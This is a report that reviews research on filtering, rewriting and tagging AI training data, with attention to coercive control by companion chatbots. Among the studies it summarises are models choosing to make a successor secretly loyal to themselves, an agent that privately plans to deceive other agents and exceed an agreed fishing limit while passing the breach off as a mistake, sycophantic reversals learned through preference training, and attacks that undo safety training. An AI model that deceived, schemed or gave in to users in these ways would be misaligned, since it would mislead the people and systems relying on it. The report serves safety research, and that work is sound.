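| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Raising the share of unsafe training images from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points to unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. The team describes the second row as a 17-fold amplification of the unsafe share in training. That is misleading, because most of that row's 20.6% unsafe output was present without any unsafe training images, and because the figure depends on how many of the test prompts ask for unsafe content. On the 1,000 safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images.

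The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when the corpus held about eight million images and 26.2% when it held one million. If this holds more generally, a developer who doubles the size of a corpus doesn't need a stricter filter, as long as the harmful share stays the same.

### Unsafe output without unsafe training images

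The 16.6% in the first row came from a model trained on a corpus in which the classifier had flagged nothing. Friedrich and colleagues tried several changes to find out why unsafe output persisted:

- Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged reduced unsafe output to 13.6%.
- Replacing the text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, with one trained to ignore unsafe concepts reduced it to 9.6%.
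- Training on real photographs instead of AI-generated images, again with nothing flagged, increased it to 23.1%.

The 13.6% result may reflect random variation between training runs. The team trained the 0% model five times with different random seeds, and average unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a three-point difference between single runs could be chance. The safer encoder and the real photographs produced larger changes, which are harder to attribute to chance.

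The team thinks missed unsafe images are unlikely to explain the remaining unsafe output, partly because most of the other classifiers flagged only 1% of the "clean" corpus. But in the team's results, having 1.2% unsafe images in the training data raises unsafe output by four percentage points, so 1% could matter. The model trained on the corpus that all four classifiers had passed provides better evidence, because 13.6% of the images it produced were still unsafe. The team suspects that the generator can combine things it learned from safe images into unsafe ones. For example, a model that has seen knives, people and red liquid may be able to generate a stabbing without having seen a picture of one.

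Fine-tuning undid much of the benefit. The team fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe output from the 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The other models' output also became less safe, and the gap between the 0% and 9.6% training conditions shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. This probably happened because fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images of whatever the prompt described, including unsafe subjects.

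### What may carry over to text

The experiments on C4, the Pile and Reddit text also found that more toxic training text leads to more toxic output, and that some harmful output persists after filtering. Even with the strictest filter on C4, the model had a 55% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts to continue a toxic sentence opening, down from 84.6%.

Text seems to be an exception to the finding that harmful training data has no effect on outputs from ordinary prompts. For non-toxic sentence openings, filtering C4 reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 41.8% to 19.8%. If all the openings were equally risky, about 2% of single continuations would have been toxic before filtering and 0.9% after.

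The effect of fine-tuning may not carry over to text models either. In Li's experiment, fine-tuning the clean model on instructions made it slightly less toxic, and developers of text models usually include refusals in post-training. The 9.6% reached with a safer text encoder has no direct equivalent in language models, which have no separate component for interpreting prompts. *No Safe Dose* also provides no evidence on the recognition side of the trade-off, because the team didn't test whether the image models could recognise unsafe images.

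Nudity and sexual content in the output increased steadily with the share of unsafe training images, but hateful content and self-harm showed no significant relationship. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, but that whether an image is humiliating depends more on context. Coercive control may also depend more on context, since a model could assemble a controlling message from ordinary sentences without having been trained on one.

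### A hypothesis about coercive language

The trade-off suggests that a model trained on data filtered to remove all coercive language might fail to recognise coercion when a victim asks about it. For example, a woman might ask whether it is normal that her partner wants a message every half hour and expects her to get permission before seeing her sister. A model that had never seen such rules as part of a harmful pattern might tell her that he sounds caring. This is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments tested coercive language.

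The nearest evidence comes from medical text, which Rathi and Radford filtered out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Probes on these models separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, but were worse at distinctions within medicine, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that recognising medical words was easy because the models only had to detect unfamiliar words. Toxicity is harder because the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, which could explain why filtering makes models worse at recognising it.

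By that reasoning, coercion should be even harder to recognize, because a model trained without any coercive text would have seen "text me when you get there" many times, nearly always from someone who meant well.

The strongest reason to doubt the hypothesis is that a model could learn about coercion from text that discusses it. Leaflets, court reports and survivors' accounts explain why half-hourly messages can be a warning sign, which the messages themselves rarely do. If the filter kept such text, the model might still recognise coercion well. The non-toxic Reddit sentences that failed to improve recognition of toxicity don't rule this out, because most were probably ordinary conversation rather than explanations of abuse. However, a filter would remove some of the explanatory text by mistake, which could harm recognition more than the removals the developer intended.

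For now, this kind of loss is probably limited, because existing filters seem likely to miss most calm, controlling messages. The risk would grow if developers added filters for individual harms, as Reflection plans to do for its Beam models. Such filtering might also barely change how often a model produces coercive text, as happened with hateful images. Post-training on labelled examples could restore some of the model's ability to recognise coercion, although recognition didn't fully recover in Longpre's experiment.

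A developer could test the hypothesis by training a model on each of four corpora. One would contain both coercive messages and discussion of coercion, one only the messages, one only the discussion, and one neither, with unrelated text added to keep them the same length. After identical post-training, each model would answer questions from people in controlling relationships and also play a partner in roleplay. If recognition of coercion fell only in the models trained without the discussion, a developer could remove coercive messages without making the model less useful to victims, provided the filter could tell the two kinds of text apart. If recognition also fell in the model trained on only the discussion, removing the messages would make the model less useful to victims, and the roleplay would show whether it had at least made the model less controlling.

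## How filtering changes what a model knows and how it behaves

Developers filter training data either to stop a model from learning something, such as how to make a virus more infectious, or to stop it from behaving in a certain way, such as insulting people. Toxicity filters partly achieve the second aim, but they also make models worse at recognising abuse. Filters for dangerous knowledge have had more lasting effects. Those results may not apply to filtering meant to stop a companion chatbot from controlling its user, because controlling someone takes very little specialised knowledge.

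### Weapons knowledge

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment in filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues scored every document in a pretraining corpus with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered documents, using multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to such weapons.

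Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%, and the team measured the reduction relative to what the unfiltered model achieved above that level:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting chance makes sense because a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. But even the unfiltered model knew few of the answers. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k), so k was about 12% before filtering and 8% after. The team gives each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. Scores on general knowledge, harmless science, prose and code didn't drop significantly.

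The experiment also showed that a classifier's test score can be misleading. The team had no labelled documents, so it had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.96 on these documents, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team tried using it as a second step after the small model. This two-step filter didn't reduce the trained model's weapons knowledge at all, while the small model alone produced the 33% reduction. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents. The guard model CompanionGuard, trained on generated dialogues, likewise did much worse on real ones.

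### How long the ignorance lasts

Anthropic didn't test whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered for biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

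1. A blocklist contains key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus.
2. A classifier reads the others and removes those that score above a threshold. This stage can rescue a page that mentions pathogens only to advise people to cover their coughs.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The team used it only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, and only for one of its two main filtered models. For the first 500 billion tokens, the team removed every document that the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total, from both models' training data. The results therefore mostly reflect the effect of a fairly crude word list. Even so, the models' general abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

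The researchers had to revise WMDP before using it, because always choosing the longest answer to its biology questions gives an accuracy of 46%, well above chance. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the other models' protection.

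Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models were originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They think finding good training text would be harder, since building the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000. The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

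Filtering is now a standard point of comparison in this field. For example, *DETER* (2026) uses it as the main baseline for a method intended to make knowledge harder to restore through training.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document also removes its harmless text, but keeping a mostly harmless one can leave a few dangerous sentences in the corpus. Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, which was one reason they filtered individual tokens in their experiments on medical text.

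Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the tokens. To measure the effect, they calculated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, although 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

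Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse. After being trained to decline medical questions, the model whose training data had tokens replaced declined them about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

These results depended on good labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To simulate worse classifiers, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its verdicts. If a classifier has accuracy a and a share r of its verdicts are flipped, its error rate is

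1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

so flipping 5% of the verdicts raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate, because a large model with enough computing can still learn most other subjects from what remains, although the stricter filters made models somewhat worse at everything.

Random flips are a fairly gentle test, because mistakes about coercion would probably follow a pattern, such as low scores for all polite demands. Rathi and Radford also tested less random mistakes by training a strong classifier on labels from a weak one. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one at labelling tokens, but not at labelling documents. This is mildly encouraging for token-level filters, though the weak classifier could at least roughly recognise medical text.

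### Text about AI

Knowledge filters remove facts that a model might otherwise repeat or use. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) investigated whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. If most stories about AI involve machines that deceive their makers, a model trained on those stories might predict that an AI assistant will do the same.

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed in their text about AI. They used a blocklist to remove most of this text from one corpus. It flagged any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other corpora kept the text and added generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice and make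 either the good or the bad decision.

To measure misalignment, the team wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The generated documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The team held back the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from different source texts, to test whether the effect extended to new situations.

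The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column covers the first group of scenarios after post-training, with the model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training corpus | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, new scenarios | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
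| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| AI text removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate on the covered scenarios by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. Doing both lowered the rate by only five points more than adding good examples alone. Those five points were more than half of the base model's remaining misalignment, but the difference between the two models mostly disappeared after post-training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with both changes had a slightly higher misalignment rate (15.6%) than the model with only the good examples (13.2%).

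Tice and colleagues' explanation is that a filtered model has read almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The good examples show this, and they often describe the bad option and why the AI rejected it. After reading thousands of these examples, a model has a clear pattern to follow, so it matters less whether it has also read about misbehaving AIs such as HAL 9000.

The comparison somewhat favours adding text, because the team generated the good examples to match the test scenarios, while the blocklist was crude enough to remove a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. Since the blocklist also removed text like this, the 14-point improvement can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about evil machines. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in a real situation.

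Adding bad examples made the base model worse on the covered scenarios, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. When the bad examples were added only near the end of base training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 42% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. The first result resembles the finding by Li's team that models trained on some 4chan text were easier to make less toxic afterwards.

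### Descriptions of users

In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on four sets of generated documents about how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks, occupations and document types but attributed different motives to most users. In a prosocial document, researchers might use AI to make findings accessible to the public, while in the matching antisocial one they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other two sets described legitimate self-interest and simply getting the job done.

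The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It was also the most likely to help with malicious requests, so training on text about bad users didn't make it more accurate or more careful.

In a trust game, each model started with $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received triple the amount and could return part of it. When a record of ten earlier exchanges showed that the other player had kept nearly everything, the antisocial model sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. It had apparently become wary of people in particular rather than of losing money. Without a record, the effect was less clear. The antisocial model sent strangers less than the prosocial model did but more than the original model, even though it reported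 less trust in people on a questionnaire.

The researchers also had five AI agents fish for 12 months in a simulated lake that overfishing would empty. Five copies of the original model kept the lake stocked for the full year. When the antisocial model replaced one of them, the fish ran out early in all 15 runs. When the prosocial model replaced one instead, 14 of 15 groups kept the lake stocked all year. In every run, the antisocial agent's private notes showed that it planned to mislead the others in its first month. In one run, it planned to exceed an agreed limit by an amount small enough to pass off as a mistake, then apologised and did it again.

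That mixture of apology and repetition partly resembles coercive control, although the agent was deceiving other agents about fish. When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning tokens, the model endorsed their account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Its behaviour changed less predictably than its stated beliefs with the share of antisocial documents.

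Kumar and colleagues added documents to a finished model rather than removing any from a pretraining corpus, so their experiment can't show what a filter would do. The documents also stated users' motives outright, which most web pages don't. The results still suggest a problem for filters like HarmFormer that keep text discussing a harm and remove text promoting it. Such a filter would keep a policy brief about people misusing AI, yet briefs like that helped make the model deceptive. A leaflet about coercive control is probably less risky, because it presents control as something wrong that some partners do, while the antisocial documents presented exploitation as what most users want.

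### Which pattern coercive roleplay would follow

No published experiment appears to have removed manipulation, romance or roleplay from a pretraining corpus and then measured how the model treats a partner. Any conclusion about coercive roleplay is therefore an inference from results on other kinds of text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering might work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily work them out. A model doesn't need such precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. O'Brien's team tested models that Maini's team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

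*Alignment Pretraining* complicates this distinction because removing text changed the models' behaviour, and part of the effect survived post-training. Further fine-tuning on 730 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions barely changed their misalignment rates, though this training was not meant to make them misbehave. The filter probably had an effect partly because text about AI nearly always contains a word such as "robot" or "AI", which makes it easy to find. A filter's effect may depend on how rare and recognisable the relevant text is, regardless of whether that text teaches a fact or a way of behaving.

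By that standard, some of what a coercive chatbot could say would be fairly easy to filter. Instructions for secretly tracking a partner's phone contain technical terms and probably appear on relatively few pages. A manual on isolating a girlfriend from her friends at least has an explicit purpose. If a corpus contains 1,000 such pages and a filter catches 90% of them, only 100 remain.

Text that shows how a controlling partner behaves is much more common. Jealous husbands, lovers who won't accept a refusal and parents who decide whom their daughter may marry appear in novels, film scripts and advice forums. If ten million documents contained such scenes, a filter with the same 90% recall would miss a million of them, and existing filters probably catch far fewer than 90%.

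The amount of fiction in training data makes this plausible. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an investigation that found about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that fan fiction and erotica are also common on the web, and that about half of the fiction requests in a collection of chatbot conversations were for fan fiction. Removing such text would therefore make a model worse at a kind of writing many users want.

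Roland and So's experiment is probably the closest test so far of leaving romance out of training data. They compared a version of BERT, an early Google language model, trained only on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels, many of them romance or fantasy. Fiction had a significant effect on how the model generated characters. But the comparison left out every novel, not just those with controlling lovers, and BERT fills in missing words rather than holding a conversation.

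*Alignment Pretraining* offers weak evidence that fiction might matter less than this suggests. The team also tried adding stories with a well-behaved AI character, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These were much less effective than documents directly describing how an AI acts in a dangerous situation. The team suggests this is because stories spend most of their words on plot and scenery. However, the test questions were about AI safety. A chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend is already in a story, so it may draw on fiction more heavily than an assistant answering such questions.

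Post-training research provides stronger evidence that the way a model treats people can be hard to trace to particular documents. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of this behaviour rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team found no example of the behaviour in the training pairs, and removing up to 60,000 examples singled out by an attribution method had little effect.

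The behaviour seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In a large part of the data, the better answers came from a bigger model that often gave in to users, and the worse ones came from a small model that rarely did. Olmo 3 apparently learned the difference. When the researchers trained on that part of the data alone, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped which answers counted as better, it fell to 0.6%. If control can spread in the same way, a developer could remove every coercive scene from the pretraining corpus and still get a controlling chatbot because of the model that wrote its post-training data. Nobody has tested this for control, which is almost the opposite of giving in to users.

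A manner can also appear in nearly everything a model writes. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), researchers instructed a model to adopt various behaviours, including threatening the user, while it answered ordinary prompts. They then discarded every answer in which a second model detected any trace of the behaviour. For threats, this removed nearly all the full-length answers, and the researchers had to relax the limit to keep enough. The second model may have been oversensitive, but a filter that strict might leave very little of a corpus of romantic fiction.

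Two of the limits that O'Brien and colleagues found would probably be more serious for coercive roleplay than for biological weapons. Their filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, and people who create companion characters already describe the character's personality in the prompt. A model that had read no stories about possessive lovers could still follow a description of one. Their filter also benefits because good training text on biological weapons is hard to get, whereas any capable chatbot can write thousands of examples of controlling dialogue in an afternoon.

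A developer could test for that difference by training one model on a corpus filtered for controlling relationships and another on the unfiltered corpus, then fine-tuning both on increasing numbers of controlling dialogues and measuring how often each produces controlling behavior toward a simulated partner. If the filtered model needed tens of thousands of dialogues to match the unfiltered one, coercive roleplay would be hard to relearn after filtering, as knowledge of biology is. If it needed only fifty, the filter would have removed little more than a habit that the model could easily regain.

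## Keeping harmful text but rewriting or marking it

When a filter deletes a harmful page, the model loses a chance to learn what that kind of harm looks like. Developers can instead rewrite the page, mark it as harmful, or move it to a separate file that other people can inspect. Maini and colleagues combined rewriting and marking in a method they call safety pretraining (NeurIPS 2025). They report that it cut the success rate of attacks on their models from 38.8% to 8.4%. About half of that drop came from changes to the training text, and the rest also required a special way of generating replies.

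### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The method starts with a classifier that scores training pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score web pages under a written rubric, then trained a small embedding model to predict those scores. They describe the training set as 10,000 examples, but an appendix lists 39,000: 30,000 web pages, most of them clean, and 3,000 toxic texts each from 4chan, ToxiGen and Jigsaw's comments. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, applies the rubric directly, and each page gets the higher of the two scores.

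The rubric is broad, with scores of 1 for mild swearing, a mention of alcohol or "mild romantic situations", 2 for a minor insult, 3 for stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content, 4 for slurs and encouragement of self-harm, and 5 for hate speech and violent threats. None of the levels mentions isolating, monitoring or manipulating someone, so a message from a man who wants his partner to check with him before she sees her sister could score 0, or 1 for being romantic.

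On held-out pages, the two models together flagged 95% of those that GPT-4o mini had scored 1 or higher. They gave a score of at least 3 to 75% of the pages that GPT-4o mini had scored 3 or higher. On the same two groups of pages, the guard model Llama Guard found 10% and 26% respectively, and the profanity-check filter found 3% and 9%. The comparison is a bit unfair because neither was built for this rubric, and a guard model isn't meant to flag a page for mentioning beer. The team does not report precision, but notes that the combined classifier scored many safe pages too high.

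### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Pages that score 0 go into the corpus unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrites pages that score 1 to 3 in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast for schoolchildren, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Its instructions are to keep all the ideas, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. The rewritten text totals more than 100 billion tokens.

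In one example, the original page is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong, which the caption doesn't do. But the published excerpt of the rewrite leaves out Duluth and the year, and the child describes people "hanging from trees", although the caption doesn't mention trees.

For pages that score 4 or 5, the method uses two kinds of generated text. The first kind is dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The second kind, which the team calls moral education, consists of articles that Llama writes from these dialogues about the ethical principle involved. Both resemble the examples of well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added to their corpora, since they show the model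 what to do as well as what to avoid.

The team also trains the model on unsafe text with a special marker, or tag, inserted at random positions amounting to 5% of the text's length. The model learns to expect the tag near unsafe content. A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses this expectation when the finished model writes a reply:

1. The model extends several candidate replies by one token.
2. For each candidate, it calculates the probability that the tag would come next.
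3. The procedure discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the likeliest of the remaining candidates and repeats the process.

Because the procedure always discards half, it only compares candidates with each other. If every candidate is harmful, some of them will survive.

### Which steps reduced attack success

Attack success here is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, as judged by a language model. The 38.8% and 8.4% come from models that had gone through ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics fine-tuning, the rates were 1.6% for the ordinary model and 0% for the model trained with the full method. The headline result therefore concerns how well safe behaviour survives later training. The table shows the results as the team added each step.

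| Training text and method | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Tags and Safe Beam Search added | 8.4% | −14.6 |

Moral education brought the smallest gain, although Maini and colleagues write that it brought the largest. They give 20.0% for that step in their text and 23.0% in their chart, and even the lower figure would make the gain only 5.1 points. They also added the steps in a fixed order, so the table can't show how well each would work alone.

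The last step made the largest difference, but the results don't separate the effect of the tags from that of the search. This matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can generate replies without the search. Without tags and search, the mathematics training raised attack success from 0.7% to 23.0%, so the changes to the text gave only partial protection.

The team also tried introducing the tag only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining. Attack success was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tag was part of pretraining. However, the model tagged during pretraining had also read the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, which the other model apparently had not. Compared with untagged models trained on similar text, the tag lowered attack success by about 9 points when introduced during instruction tuning and about 15 points when introduced during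 pretraining. Tagging during pretraining still looks better, but by less than the difference between 30% and 8%.

The average score on nine general benchmarks barely changed, from 42.8% with unfiltered text to 42.9% with all the text changes. Accuracy on trivia questions fell slightly, from 35.2% to 33.3%, possibly because rewriting removed some facts.

Surprisingly, training only on safe pages made the model easier to attack. The team attributes this to the model never learning how to respond to unsafe text, which fits the finding that toxicity filtering weakens recognition of toxic text. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found something similar. The researchers trained models only on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then switched to a mixture that included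 the rewritten pages and refusals. With ordinary generation, the base model trained entirely on safe text was the least safe, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest.

With Safe Beam Search, starting the tags at the beginning generally worked best, except in a test where an algorithm searched for strings of text that would make the model comply. In that test, starting at 20% or 60% was better. Models that started the tags earlier also saw more of the added text, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

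### One controlling exchange, caught and missed

The table shows what a model would read if a crawler had copied the earlier invented exchange, in which a chatbot boyfriend asks a woman to text him every half hour. The rewritten version and the refusal are also invented.

| Treatment | Classifier flags the exchange | Classifier scores it 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The original exchange |
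| Rewriting | "He says he is worried, but a message every half hour lets him keep watch on her." | The original exchange |
| Refusal | A user asks how to make his girlfriend check in, and an assistant declines and explains why | The original exchange |
| Tagging | The original exchange with tags scattered through it | The original exchange, without tags |

If the classifier misses the exchange, all four treatments leave it unchanged. For example, if the classifier flags 300 of 1,000 such exchanges, the other 700 stay in the corpus as they are. Rewriting the 300 flagged exchanges would at least add explanations of what is wrong with them, which deletion wouldn't.

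Misses might harm tagging less than the table suggests. If the classifier flags 30% of controlling exchanges and tags are inserted at 5% of positions in those, the average chance of a tag at any point in a controlling exchange is 1.5%. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of caring messages, the chance in a caring message is 0.05%. Safe Beam Search only needs to rank candidates, so this 30-fold difference could be enough to favour the caring reply. But the classifier's misses probably follow a pattern. If it flags only exchanges that contain an insult, the model will learn to avoid insults and may still make polite demands.

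The classifier could also flag the exchange for the wrong reason, such as the word "sweetheart". The rewriting prompts don't include the classifier's reason, so Llama would have to detect the controlling behavior without help. The rule that every sentence must be safe on its own wouldn't help, because most of the boyfriend's sentences already meet it. Llama might then write a cheerful lesson about letting people know where you are, which could teach a model trained on it that sending messages every half hour is polite.

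Minder and colleagues found many false positives among the texts this classifier scored highest, including chemical safety data sheets. A filter would delete such a sheet, but the full method could turn it into a refusal to discuss chemicals. However, in a test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one.

### The cost in computing

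A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and six to train on one. These rules give a rough idea of the costs for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens:

- Training: 6 × 1.7 billion × 600 billion ≈ 6.1 × 10²¹ operations
- Scoring, if Qwen2.5-7B read every token once: 2 × 7 billion × 600 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹
- Writing 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B: 2 × 8 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹

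Scoring could therefore take more compute than training the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, scoring would add only about 3% to the training compute, and writing would add less than 1%. Maini and colleagues also offer the embedding classifier, refusals and moral education articles for download, so other developers can reuse them. Safe Beam Search takes extra compute for every reply because the model must process many candidates (Sam's team kept ten at a time).

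### The rewriting model's voice

Rewriting can also add the rewriting model's style and biases to the training data. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of a small corpus. Rewriting these sentences reduced social bias surprisingly little, and less than deleting them did. The researchers suspect that the rewrites introduced Llama's style and biases. Rewriting did slightly improve the trained model's general performance.

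Other rewriting methods try to change the wording without changing the meaning. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, guide a model to find toxic passages in a corpus and rewrite only those. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes how a sufficiently capable general model can do this without special training on toxic text. These methods suit text that makes a reasonable point rudely. But they could make controlling language harder to detect, because the harm is in its meaning. "Be home by ten, you idiot" might become "Please be home by ten", which still imposes a curfew but no longer contains an insult that a toxicity filter could find.

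Survivors' accounts have the opposite problem because they often describe harm explicitly. An account of being hit or threatened could easily score 3, and Llama would then rewrite it for schoolchildren. Most of the prompts call for a positive or reassuring ending, and several call for traumatic content to be removed or rephrased. The team's early prompts produced "overly sanitized" text that often left out critical details. The final prompts kept more facts, but they would probably still remove a survivor's anger, doubts and exact memory of what a partner said. Those words may be what a model most needs to recognise similar messages.

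Tagging keeps the survivor's words but treats them as unsafe. The tags are scattered at random, so they don't show whether the dangerous part is the partner's threat or the survivor's description of it. A model that avoids everything resembling tagged text might also avoid talking frankly about abuse. Adding a comment to the original, as Minder and colleagues do with flagged documents, seems better for testimony because the comment can explain who said what.

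### Storing flagged text separately

Two related projects kept their most toxic documents out of training but released them as a separate part of the corpus. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) did this for Portuguese, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) did it for Hindi. In both projects, Qwen2.5-32B rated a sample of documents for toxicity on a five-point scale, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored the rest. Documents that scored above 3 went into the separate part.

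| Corpus | Main part | Separate part | Share of documents set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 372 million documents | 2.9 million documents | 0.8% |
| Hindi | 83.1 million documents | 498,892 documents | 0.6% |

Most developers delete what they filter out, so outsiders can't check it. With these corpora, anyone can label a random sample from each part and estimate both precision and recall. This is worth checking because the Portuguese classifier had an F1 of only 0.70 at separating toxic from other documents. An auditor could also find out why the Hindi documents in the separate part are nearly three times as long on average as those in the main part. A single toxic passage may have been enough to exclude a long and mostly harmless document.

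The separate part also gives anyone who wants to train an abusive model a ready-made collection of harmful text. A developer worried about this could give access only to researchers, but then fewer people could check the filter. Storage costs little, since the separate Portuguese documents take up 7.8 gigabytes, less than 1% of the corpus.

Maini and colleagues propose another aid to auditing, a "report card" for each dataset that shows its distribution of safety scores and how often it contains certain harmful phrases, including "sexual coercion", "coercive seduction" and "pressure for sex". People who write about coercion use such phrases far more often than people who practise it, so the count could rise with the number of leaflets about abuse and miss controlling messages entirely. Labelled samples from both parts of a corpus would be more informative, provided the annotators' guidelines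 covered control.

Developers who rewrite pages could store the originals in the same way, linked to the new versions. An auditor could then check which facts and perspectives the rewriting had removed, and the developer could put a survivor's own account back into the next corpus.
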